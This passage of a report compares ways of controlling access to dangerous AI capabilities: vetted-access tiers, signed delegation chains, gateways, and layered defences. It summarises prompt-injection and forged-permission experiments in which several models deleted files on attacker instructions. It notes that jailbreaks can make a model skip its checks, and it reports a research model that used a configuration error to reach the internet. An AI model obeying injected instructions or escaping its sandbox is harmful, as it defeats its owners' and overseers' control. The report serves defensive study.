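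Independent researchers also get less access. An individual can have Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however skilled they are, so a freelancer who develops exploits must join or found a firm that qualifies. Anthropic has some reason for the rule, because a firm can impose controls and discipline that a single person cannot. Still, bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers find many of the flaws that companies miss. Anthropic offers open-source projects free scans and has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure them. These offers help volunteers fix more flaws, but they do not replace direct use of the model for people whose research depends on it.

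Researchers abroad may hold qualifications that a provider doesn't recognise, or live where no equivalent exists. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and reviewing such applicants by hand in the meantime. But manual review is slow, and reviewers will find it harder to check a small laboratory in a country they know little about.

### Who counts as a defender

A company that controls a dangerous model has to decide who can use it, and a refusal can now put a security firm at a serious disadvantage. In April, Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy, described these access programmes as quasi-regulatory structures that private companies had built without a formal government mandate. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, so some applicants may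 be its competitors.

Anthropic publishes its requirements and general grounds for refusal, gives applicants a lower tier of access while it considers them for a higher one, and lets those it rejects apply again after seven days. These measures do protect applicants against careless mistakes, but they help less when a firm disagrees with the policy itself, because the same company reviews the second application.

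Giving the government a larger part in the decisions would make them more accountable to that country's voters, but not to defenders elsewhere. In 2026, US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, even though only vetted partners had it. When the government approved the model's return, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations.

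## The case for signed records of who authorised a request

Verified access can confirm that a security firm is genuine, but not that its newest client has agreed to an attack on the client's own server. Provenance-based authorization would add signed records of the client's consent and of each instruction that follows from it, so that software could check them before a model writes an exploit.

### What a key leaves out

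*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that API keys do not prove identity and give broad access with no finer limits on what an agent can do. People also leave the keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Vibe Agent Making's *Why Provenance Makes Dangerous AI Tools Safe to Deploy* (2026), a developer's argument for its own product, cites a count of 29 million new keys, passwords and other secrets in public code on GitHub during 2025. It also describes an attack that year in which thieves stole access tokens from a single sales-software integration, exposing more than 700 organisations without needing to write an exploit.

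Better credentials would prevent much of this. With a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a token works only alongside a private key that its owner never sends, so a stolen token is useless by itself. But even if the tester's agent had a perfectly secure login, the provider would not know which client the agent is working for or what that client has allowed.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether they may make it. With agents, knowing who made a request is less help in deciding whether to allow it, because an instruction may pass from a person to the company that runs the agent, then to the agent, to helper agents it starts, and finally to a tool. Many people also let agents use their passwords, which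 makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. Mistakes about authority matter more as agents gain the power to act. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a count of about 177,000 public agent tools in which the share that can change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Signatures, links and limits

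A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software calculates the signature from the private key and the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact text. If someone changes one digit of the message, the check fails, and nobody can practically calculate a new valid signature without the private key. Unlike an API key, the private key never has to leave its owner's computer.

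A signature proves only that someone had the private key. A fraudster can generate a pair of keys in a second and put a real company's name on them. The provider needs good reason to think a key belongs to the client before relying on signatures made with it, so signed records depend on the same identity checks as verified access.

To start a delegation chain, the client signs a record that names the security firm's public key and permits a test. The firm signs another that names the agent's key and passes the permission on. Developers can link the records with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Each record then includes the fingerprint of the one before it:

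h_n = H(record_n, h_(n−1))

Here H is the hash function and h_n is the fingerprint of record n. Anyone who alters an early record changes its fingerprint and breaks every later link. But if someone deletes the most recent records, the remaining links still match, so a checker needs a recent fingerprint from another source to notice the loss.

Each record also sets a scope, meaning the limits on what its recipient may do. In a sound design, a recipient can pass on less authority than it received but never more. If S_1 is the set of actions that the client permits, S_2 the set that the firm passes on, and so on down the chain, the checker allows a request r only if

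r ∈ S_1 ∩ S_2 ∩ … ∩ S_n

so everyone in the chain must have permitted it. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, builds this narrowing into its tokens. A firm with permission to test 200 machines could then give a helper agent access to just one.

Authority can expire at a time written in the record, or the client can revoke it early. Expiry is easy to check, but checking for revocation requires fresh information, because a record the client signed on Monday cannot contain a decision made on Tuesday.

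Independent timestamps prevent a firm from backdating a permission it wrote after an attack. The firm sends a record's fingerprint to an outside service or a public ledger, which establishes that the record existed by that time. But a timestamp doesn't show that the record is true.

### The tester's agent meets the checks

Suppose the client's security officer signs a permission for the tester's firm to attack a web application at 16 listed addresses over the next 72 hours. The firm passes this permission to the tester's agent, which asks a model for an exploit and attaches the chain. A program then checks the request:

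1. It confirms that the chain begins with a key that the provider has already linked to the client.
2. It checks every signature and fingerprint, so a forged or altered record fails.
3. It sends the agent a random number to sign. Only someone with the private key that matches the last record can do this, so copying the chain is not enough.
4. It compares the current time with the 72-hour limit and looks up whether the client has revoked the permission.
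5. It compares the target and technique with the scope.

*Provable Authority*, a proposal published in October 2026, adds a check on quantity. Its system counts each action against a limit the organisation has set and issues single-use credentials, so an agent can't reuse a permission or exceed the limit by making many small requests.

The request passes, and the model writes the exploit. On the second day, the agent finds a database server on the client's internal network and asks for an exploit for that too. The signatures are still valid and the permission has a day left, but the server's address is not among the 16, so the program rejects the request. The tester can ask the client's officer for a wider permission. A classifier could not have determined from the text alone which request was authorised, because the two might differ only in the address.

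The scope check can be evaded because the agent supplies the name of the target. An exploit for one server generally works on any other server with the same flaw, so a dishonest tester can name a permitted address, get the code and use it elsewhere. A gateway would catch this only if the agent launched the attack itself. The client's signature also does not prove that the client owns the 16 addresses, so the provider would have to establish that separately.

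Signed scopes are even harder to apply in biology. A laboratory could sign a scope such as "vaccine research on influenza", but someone must decide whether a question about surface proteins falls within it. That decision takes the same kind of judgement a classifier makes and is prone to the same kinds of error.

### Two protocols compared

Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) records how a person's authorisation reaches the agent that finally acts on it. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a small file, called a token, that accompanies a task from agent to agent. Dalugoda's company, Helixar, publishes the software. The token identifies the person and records their intent in ordinary language. It can also list the tools that agents may use and limit the number of handovers. It lasts 24 hours by default and works in only one session. Each agent adds a signed entry, called a hop, that summarises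 what it is about to do, and each signature covers everything before it.

A recipient checks the protocol version, the expiry, the original signature, the order of the hops, their signatures, their number and the session. Dalugoda estimates that these checks take under two milliseconds for a chain of ten hops. HDP can also record joint permission if the client issues one token and the firm issues a second that refers to it.

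In the current version, the issuer's key signs every hop, so a valid hop proves that the issuer recorded it, but not that the named agent produced it. Dalugoda plans to give agents their own keys in the next version. HDP also leaves enforcement to other software. The tester's request about the database server would pass all seven checks, because none compares the request with the scope.

Chain of Consciousness is meant to block such requests. The case for it comes from its own developer, Vibe Agent Making, which presents no outside test. The system keeps one chain for each agent, starting with an entry naming the organisation that created the agent, and periodically timestamps the chain in a public ledger. Before the agent requests something dangerous, a new entry must state the targets, techniques, time window and authorising person. The model checks that the chain is intact and comes from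 an authorised organisation, and that the request is within the stated scope and time window. It withholds the answer if any check fails. In the developer's hypothetical example, an agent from the security company CrowdStrike has six months of history and a permission that the client has countersigned.

Vibe Agent Making argues that forging a plausible history would cost billions of dollars because the forger would have to rewrite the public ledger, but this applies only to backdating. Someone with the organisation's signing key could start a chain today, fill it with meaningless entries and timestamp them on schedule. After six months, the chain would have a genuine six-month history. The developer also argues that a chain cannot move to another agent without breaking. This holds only while the agent's own key stays secret, since a thief who copied both the chain and the key could add the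 next entry.

| | Human Delegation Provenance | Chain of Consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | One task and its handovers | An agent's whole history |
| What a valid record proves | The issuer's key approved this person, scope and sequence of hops | The organisation's key started the chain, and its timestamped entries existed by the times shown |
| What it leaves unproved | Which agent acted, and whether the action fits the scope | Whether the entries are true, and what the user intends |
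| How permission ends | Expiry, 24 hours by default | Expiry, at a time set in the scope entry |
| Can it block a request outside the scope? | Only with other software | Yes, if the model carries out the check |

Neither developer names anyone who uses these records to control access to a dangerous capability. Both have released software, so a provider could run a trial. Signed authority is more developed in shopping. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates that tie a user's authorisation to the contents of a transaction. Shopping is a safer place to start because a shop can refund a mistaken purchase, whereas a provider cannot take back an exploit.

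### Working offline makes revocation slow

Both developers say an advantage is that a recipient can verify a record without contacting anyone. This suits isolated networks, and the failure of one central service cannot stop everyone's work. But a recipient who checks offline does not learn that a record has been revoked. If the client cancels the 72-hour test after one day, the chain still passes an offline check for two more days.

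HDP handles this with short-lived tokens, and Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters most. In a rival design, the Intent Provenance Protocol, agents check a central list of revoked permissions before every action. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) also makes current status part of verification.

For a hosted model, a central list seems better. Requests have to reach the provider's computers anyway, so offline checking gains little, while a cancelled permission or a stolen key could matter a great deal. The provider would still need a rule for when the list is unavailable. For exploit development, refusing requests until the list comes back would be safer.

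### Stolen signing keys

A thief who steals an organisation's signing key can create new chains that appear to come from it. Dalugoda excludes this from the threats HDP is meant to handle and treats it as a matter of operational security. Vibe Agent Making calls it a catastrophic failure. Organisations can lower the risk by requiring several people to sign, replacing keys regularly and keeping each key in hardware that signs without revealing it. The hardware prevents copying, but an intruder who controls a computer with access to it may still be able to obtain signatures.

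HDP uses one key for everything, so a thief who steals it can forge the hops as well as the original permission. A client's countersignature helps more, since someone who has only the firm's key cannot produce it. The thief could respond by inventing a client, so the provider would have to check every client as well as every security firm. For a firm with 50 clients a year, that means confirming the identities and keys of 50 more companies.

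### Authority is not good intent

A valid chain of signatures shows that the holders of certain keys allowed an action, but not why they allowed it or what the user will do with the result. Vibe Agent Making gives the example of a tester who has permission to attack a web application and deliberately copies the client's data while doing so. Each step passes the check until one exceeds the authorised scope. A hostile state could also set up both the client and the testing firm, in which case every signature would be authentic even though the attacker had authorised its own attack.

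Honest users can also lose control of an agent through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a page on the server it is testing. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. HDP can expose an action that has no matching record. But Dalugoda acknowledges that an agent under an attacker's influence might add a genuine hop with a misleading summary, which the protocol alone cannot detect.

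Signed records should still discourage some misuse because they connect it to named people. An employee with a career to lose has much more reason to care about that than a foreign intelligence service does. The records also create a privacy problem. HDP signs its tokens but does not encrypt them, so anyone who handles one can read its contents, which may include a person's name. Dalugoda advises issuers to use coded identifiers instead of names. A provider that wants to identify the client would then need a way to look up the codes.

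### New agents and late timestamps

One organisational key can create any number of agents, so a firm could get around limits that a provider sets for each agent. If the provider suspends an agent after 20 flagged requests, a dishonest firm with 100 agents gets 2,000 attempts. Chain of Consciousness treats a long history as a sign of legitimacy, but NIST notes that companies commonly deploy short-lived agents and says that credentials should reflect this. A rule that favoured six-month-old agents would therefore penalise good practice. Counting flags by organisation would work better, and a shared signing key makes that straightforward.

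If a firm timestamps its chain every hour, a new permission may wait nearly an hour for its timestamp, and then longer while the public ledger confirms it. The signatures work in the meantime, but nothing outside the firm shows when the record came into existence. A provider could wait for confirmation, which would hardly affect a test planned weeks ahead but could hurt a team dealing with a live break-in. Accepting the record at once and checking it later would avoid the delay, but the model would hand over the exploit before the check.

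### Few systems sign their requests

Of the 30 deployed agent systems surveyed in the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Dalugoda cites, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Surapani and colleagues also find few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace an agent's actions to a human, limit them to what that human delegated, and contest them afterwards. As long as most customers lack signed records of who authorised a request, providers must keep accepting ordinary credentials, which attackers can continue to steal.

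Vibe Agent Making argues that security improves in proportion to adoption. This is roughly right for account theft if each customer who adopts the system switches off the old login, but it doesn't hold when an attacker can choose among accounts. If 90% of customers need a signed chain to get an exploit and the rest need only a password, the attacker will target the rest. A provider could avoid this by requiring signed chains from everyone who uses a particular narrow capability. Anthropic's two higher cybersecurity tiers, which admit only organisations, would be a sensible place to start.

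The provider would also have to pick a format. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites at least three other designs from 2026, including AIP and HDP. Dalugoda notes that HDP does not work with the Intent Provenance Protocol, although both address the same problem.

### What official standards have settled

By December 2026, official guidance covered protecting ordinary credentials much better than transferring authority between agents. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the guidelines advise government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. The guidelines would help protect an agent's credentials, but they do not provide a standard record of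 a client's consent.

Several established standards provide part of what these records need. OAuth 2.0 lets someone give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password, and SPIFFE gives programs their own identities. NIST recommends building on these. It also points to newer work such as Transaction Tokens, which would carry an authorisation through a series of people and agents and narrow its scope along the way. An industry effort to tie consumer agents' credentials to their users is still at an early stage.

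The designers of new protocols doubt that OAuth is enough. *AIP* objects that it requires central servers and that its tokens contain no delegation chain. Dalugoda is less critical, noting that an OAuth extension can already represent nested delegation and describing HDP as a complement to it. Relying on a central server is less of a drawback than *AIP* suggests, at least for dangerous capabilities, because a server is also a convenient place to revoke a permission.

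NIST's own project on agent identity would demonstrate how to identify and authorise agents, but it has not reached that stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the project's draft concept paper, came out in February, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) counts more than 600 formal responses. The notice for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still called the project "planned". In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a blog post that has no force as a standard. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, reads the concept paper as leaving open what should happen when one agent starts a second that calls a third, which is the situation delegation chains are supposed to handle.

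Work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, was also at an early stage. In March, HDP was an individual submission that no working group there had adopted, and in May a separate draft on auditing agents' delegation was still in progress. Governments have the same problem. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified way for its agencies to establish an agent's identity.

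Companies are selling controls before the standards are ready. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines restrictions on running agents with optional hardware monitoring.

### When the checker skips the check

Vibe Agent Making wants the model itself to verify the chain just before it produces a dangerous answer, so that a thief who has got past the account checks would face another barrier. But a jailbreak might get the model to skip the verification or treat a failed check as a pass, however strong the signatures are. The developer ranks this as the most fundamental weakness of its system and accepts that refusal training and controls in the serving layer are still necessary.

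Separate software could check the chain before the request reaches the model. Verifying a signature is a fixed calculation, so the wording of the prompt cannot change the result. Surapani and colleagues want a new decision each time an agent tries to use a tool, and they do not trust the agent that plans the work to judge its own actions. Such software can reliably compare an address with a list of 16. But if the client has written the scope in ordinary language, something still has to interpret it, and the best available interpreter may be another language model.

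## Should the model or separate software decide?

A permission such as "test the shop but don't disturb customers" needs interpretation, unlike a list of addresses. A language model interprets such permissions well, but an attacker may be able to persuade it to accept a reading that suits the attacker. Developers disagree about whether the model should decide what it is allowed to do or a gateway should apply fixed rules whatever the model concludes.

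The case for letting the model decide is that it understands the request. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic says it wants Claude to bring judgment and nuance to real decisions. A fixed rule covers only the situations its author thought of. If a permitted address turned out to belong to a hospital's emergency system, the rule would still allow the attack, while a model might stop and ask. Models also seem to contain usable information about whether an action is authorised. *The Agent Knew* (2026) used a model's internal states to predict unauthorised actions and intervened when it predicted one. The success rate of attacks on one model, Gemma 4, fell from 11.7% to 5.7% with no loss of ordinary work, a real improvement, though attacks still succeeded about half as often as before.

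*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) objects that when a prompt sets the rules, the same model must read hostile text and enforce its own limits. An attack that misleads the model can therefore disable the safeguard too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly tells its customers that authorisation through prompts alone is insufficient, and recommends a fixed check before the tool runs, regardless of how the agent arrived at the request.

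The underlying principle, which security engineers call complete mediation, is that every action must be checked when the agent attempts it, not just at login. Surapani and colleagues connect this to an old problem, the confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. An agent with a client's password can easily become one, because an attacker only has to redirect it after it has passed the permission check.

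### Fifteen models and one gateway

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, measured how often models let this happen in eight scenarios, each of which encouraged the agent to use a tool reserved for its owner. The scenarios came from an earlier study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents that had access to email, files and a command line. Every model was supposed to face each scenario five times, at different randomness settings, and Kodathala counted an attempt if the model made the dangerous call in any of the five runs.

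| Scenarios with at least one dangerous call | Models |
|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 4 of 8 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5 |
| 3 of 8 | GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| 2 of 8 | Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, MiniMax M3, MiMo V2.5 Pro |
| 0 of 8 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 3 of 4 (the provider's rate limits cut the test short) | Qwen3 Max |

Across all the models, 44 of the 116 pairings of model and scenario (38%) counted as attempts. The counting rule makes this a worst-case measure. A model that made the dangerous call 10% of the time would have a 41% chance of being counted (1 − 0.9^5), so the result for Opus 4.8 doesn't mean that it obeys half of all such attacks. The measure is useful for assessing the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but much less useful for estimating how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary use.

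More expensive models were not reliably better at refusing. Opus 4.8 was the most expensive, at just under one cent per case, and the cheapest model cost about a twentieth of that. Fable 5, the only model with no attempts, cost slightly less than Opus 4.8.

Kodathala's gateway blocked every attempt. It runs on a separate computer, where the agent can't read or change its rules. Each user's messages carry a code calculated with that user's secret key, so text that merely claims to come from the owner has no effect. The gateway links the agent's tool calls to whoever sent the latest verified message, then checks whether that person's role allows the tool and the details of the call. The decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, while the model took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds to reply, and it added no model fees.

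The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the rules reserved these tools for the owner and the test had registered every caller as someone else. A comparison with parts of the design removed was more informative. The full gateway blocked all nine cases, while a version that checked the details of each call but not who made it blocked four. Without the identity check, the software could not distinguish the owner from an impostor who gave the same command, so it had to allow both or block both.

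Fixed rules also blocked legitimate work. Kodathala ran the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection. Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash resisted all the attacks without a gateway, and adding a gateway was a net loss for them. It stopped seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%.

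Another test showed why an operator might accept that loss. Kodathala put one malicious instruction in an otherwise harmless log. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused the instruction when the log was about 500 tokens long but followed it at every longer length tested, up to 48,000 tokens. The gateway's decision stayed the same because the gateway never used the log.

### Forged permission

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) gave an agent a forged memory record that claimed authority to delete files. Three older OpenAI models attempted the deletion in nearly every trial (99.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and 100% for GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1), while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. A separate software gateway rejected every deletion call that lacked a valid permission.

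That last result shows that the gateway followed its rule on the calls it received. It does not measure how hard the gateway would be to defeat, because any program that rejects calls without permission will score 100% on such calls. Leong corrected the paper in October 2026, withdrawing several headline claims from the August version, and now describes the gateway's result as true by construction. Haiku's trials are not evidence for the gateway either, because there was nothing to block.

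These results do count in favour of letting the model judge. In another of Leong's tests, Haiku carried out at least 149 of 150 legitimate deletions, so it was not simply refusing every deletion. But one Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, did fail. It resisted three variants of the attack but went along with a fourth, which blended into routine work, in 69.3% of trials.

The figures near 100% came from one forged record under a permissive system prompt. When Leong tried 50 other wordings on 29 models, the average was 1.2% under the scoring rule fixed in advance and 12.9% under a later rule that also counted deleting the folder containing the protected one. The later rule seems closer to what an owner would care about, but the 12.9% is weaker evidence because the rule was chosen after the results were in.

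Telling the model to examine the record first often helped, but the effect depended heavily on the wording. Without that instruction, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1-mini both deleted the files in all 150 trials. GPT-5.4 never deleted them when given the instruction. GPT-4.1-mini deleted them in 6 trials under one version of it, and in all 150 under a longer version that ended by telling the model to go on with the user's request. The August paper had suggested that models often recognise a forgery and act on it anyway. In the corrected tests, however, models usually voiced no suspicion, and only 25 of 509 deletions came with a clear statement of doubt.

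Leong then tested a gateway on real files with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gateway rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records before they reached the model. In the other 600 trials, the agents tried 83 times to delete something outside the folder they had permission to change, and failed every time. In 34 of those attempts, the path appeared to stay inside the folder but led out of it through a link. An earlier version of the gateway's check would have let all 34 through, which shows that programmers can get fixed rules wrong even though such rules are predictable.

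The more serious failure happened inside the permitted folder. When the malicious instruction arrived in a properly signed record and the agent held a valid permission, the agent made unwanted deletions in 31 of 42 trials. The gateway applied its policy correctly, but the policy could not distinguish a deletion the owner wanted from one an attacker had induced.

### Checking where each value came from

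*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) narrows that gap by tracing the parts of an action back to their sources. The policy writer marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction and certain fields that the application fills in. Free text from emails, web pages and tool results is untrusted. The policy also marks the details that matter most, such as the recipient of a payment.

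As the agent works, AGENTCAP records which values each source supplied. Suppose the agent proposes paying a plumber. If the user's instruction named the plumber, the payment passes this check, even if the name also appears in an email. If the name appears only in the email, AGENTCAP rejects the payment. It also checks that the policy allows the tool for the agent's stated purpose, that the agent has completed required steps, such as looking up the balance, and that it isn't collecting a forbidden combination of permissions. If every check passes, AGENTCAP issues a signed permission, which in the banking example covers one payment within 30 seconds. A separate gateway verifies that permission before the call reaches the bank.

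Each denial lowers the agent's trust score by 30%. Three denials in a row reduce a starting score of 0.8 to 0.27, below the 0.3 threshold at which the agent loses all its permissions. An attacker therefore has few chances to probe for a gap.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested two models on AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks, and on InjecAgent, a similar test with 1,054.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, no gateway | Same, with AGENTCAP | User's task completed under attack, no gateway | Same, with AGENTCAP |
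|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

When there was no attack, AGENTCAP reduced the share of tasks completed by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o required only a written reply, which the gateway does not examine. Others used a detail that the policy had not protected or a source that it had not labelled. No attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 under the same policies, so the model itself probably resisted some attacks that the policies would have allowed.

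The results are strong, but they come from a single run of each test. The researchers wrote the policies themselves, using the tests' tool descriptions and user tasks, though they finalized the policies before the evaluation and did not write rules against particular attacks. They have not yet tested AGENTCAP against attackers who adapt to it.

For the penetration tester's agent, the client's signed list could be the trusted source, so an address that appeared only on a page of the target server would fail the check. The method is harder to apply when the client permits tests on a whole network, because the agent has to learn the individual addresses from scans, and scan results are untrusted text. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) warns that a guardrail that reacts to a tool's influence alone may treat legitimate work as an attack. A tool can supply a value that the user's instruction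 requires without gaining authority to change the instruction.

### The price in lost work

Millstone and colleagues compared the two positions directly. Their company, Redpanda Data, uses a gateway of this kind in production. They gave four models 71 tasks in simulated office systems. In one arm, the prompt contained six rules for handling data, and the other arm added a gateway to the same prompt. The failure rate was 57.6% with the prompt alone and 0.2% with the gateway.

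That comparison somewhat overstates the gateway's advantage, because a trial counted as a failure if protected data merely reached the model, and a prompt has little control over what a tool returns. Forbidden changes to the systems, which are closer to an attack, fell from 5.5% to zero. Better evidence comes from 20 tasks in which an AI attacker could adjust its approach after each reply. The attacker caused a failure in 74.9% of completed runs with the prompt alone and 0.9% with the gateway.

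Agents finished 60.9% of the requested jobs with the gateway, down from 79.1% without it. The policy was supposed to stop some of the lost jobs. The share of trials in which the agent did useful work without a breach rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. The test concentrated on cases where the policy applied, so it can't show how often a gateway would interfere with ordinary work.

*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gateway rules, measures the tradeoff between relying on the model and using separate software. Repeating the user's request in the prompt reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 46.5% to 31.9% with almost no downside. Operators who could not tolerate any successful attack had to use the gateway, which reduced the amount of ordinary work completed by 8.3 percentage points. Repeating the request may be enough for an agent that books meetings, but the gateway is clearly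 justified for one that can launch exploits.

### Where fixed rules stop

A gateway can block connections to an address, but it can't detect whether a paragraph of text is dangerous. Kodathala says that the gateway does not evaluate content. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a toolkit that governs what agents do and leaves the model's text to a separate filter. An operator could add a classifier to the gateway, but then a model would again be making the judgement. Fixed rules therefore help least in biology, where they can limit who gets access but can't screen the answers.

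Even withholding information does not always keep it out of an answer. In four of Millstone and colleagues' trials, the gateway removed a protected email address, but the agent worked it out from the person's name and the organisation's usual format.

A gateway also fails if the agent can act without going through it. When Kodathala connected one to two existing agent programs and left their built-in tools on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action instead of the gateway. Operators can switch off the duplicate tools, or put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Kodathala thinks the strongest defense is to store all passwords on the gateway, so that an agent that gets around it has nothing to log in with. This protects a bank account well, but it is weaker against an agent that writes exploits, because an exploit may get into a system without a password. For such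 an agent, the restricted network matters more.

The policy itself may be wrong. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such policies, warns that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that its policy leaves out. Even a correct policy may allow the first steps of an attack. *AID-Guard* (2026) gave its gateway the right policy for every task, and the gateway rejected 30 of 36 dangerous calls from a DeepSeek model and 11 of 17 from a Qwen model. The six calls it allowed from each model only read data.

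Harm can also come from a combination of permitted steps. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) split protected records among several agents. Software that checked each piece separately allowed 413 of 480 prohibited uses. Software that checked the pieces together allowed none of those uses and delivered as much authorised information. Fixed rules can therefore handle some forms of decomposition if the gateway receives all the pieces and can work out what they form. The gateway failed to do so in 19 of 168 cases when the researchers split records as widely as the experiment allowed. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

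### Dividing the work

Some designs split the decision between the model and separate software. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model labels facts, such as whether an address came from the user or from an email, and fixed rules decide what follows. *PolicyGuide* (2026) gives the model more power by having it judge whether the agent has met the policy's conditions for making a change. The software blocks the change until the model judges that the conditions are met. ActGov's arrangement looks safer where the rules are clear, since an attacker has to get a particular fact mislabelled and still satisfy the rules. PolicyGuide's can handle conditions that are hard to reduce to labels, but a single wrong judgement may let through a change that should have been blocked.

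For dangerous actions, a reasonable starting point is to let the model block what the gateway would allow, but not let it permit what the gateway forbids. The model could then stop the attack on the hospital, and an attacker who misled the model could not use it to do anything the gateway forbids. The drawback is that the model would interrupt work whenever it objected without good reason.

Nobody has yet run an experiment that would settle how to divide decisions between the model and separate software. Millstone and colleagues came closest by testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without prompt rules, and with and without the gateway. The gateway helped about equally whether or not the prompt included rules, but the estimated difference was uncertain by more than 12 percentage points either way. The rules were also explicit, so the test left little room for the model's judgement to help.

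A better experiment would use the paired scoring of Zhang and colleagues. Each scenario contains a prohibited use and an authorised one, and the score is

C = (1 − D) × A

where D is 1 if the prohibited use goes through and A is 1 if the authorised one succeeds. A system that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that allows everything. Some pairs should turn on an exact list of addresses, others on permission written in ordinary language, and others on whether a paragraph of text is dangerous. Researchers would run the same current models in four arrangements: the model deciding alone, the gateway deciding alone, the gateway deciding with a veto for the model, and the model labelling facts for the gateway. Someone outside the team would write the policies before seeing the attacks, and the attackers would have time to learn from each refusal.

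The test would need around 3,000 independent trials to support a failure rate below 0.1%, because even if no prohibited use got through in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. Repeating a few attacks thousands of times would not count, since those trials would not be independent. If the gateway did better on permissions written as lists and the model did better on those written in ordinary language, providers should write as much of each permission as possible as a list and leave the rest to the model. If the model alone matched the combined systems against adaptive attackers, the argument for a gateway would rest mainly on stability. That argument has some support. Leong sent the same kind of request to GPT-4.1 and found that one version of the service behind that name attempted the forbidden deletion in 1 of 126 trials, while another did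 so in 16 of 74.

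## Do several layers protect better than one?

A gateway that lets the model refuse requests already has two layers, and most commercial services have more. Security engineers call using several layers "defence in depth", and they hope each layer will stop some of the attacks that get past the others.

The Frontier Model Forum argues for layering because every known safeguard has gaps. Developers combine layers so that one can catch what another misses, and they can vary the combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests more reliably may need fewer restrictions on who can use it. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also reports that all current techniques are flawed but that layering them can give much stronger protection.

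OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, applies defence in depth to a model's whole life. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the safeguards cover research, use by employees and public release, and that a model must pass a safety review before moving between these stages. OpenAI had learned from a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI's monitors detected it. Defence in depth is supposed to work this way, with one layer catching another's failure. The incident involved a model's own behaviour and not a customer's misuse, but the same reasoning applies to misuse, as does the need for extra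 computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

### The arithmetic of layers

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently and any one is enough to prevent harm, all ten will fail once in ten billion times.

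A more realistic service might have three layers. Suppose an input classifier passes 10% of an attacker's attempts, the model's refusals pass 5% and an output classifier passes 20%. If the layers fail independently, an attempt that has passed one layer is no more likely than any other to pass the next, and the share that gets through all three is

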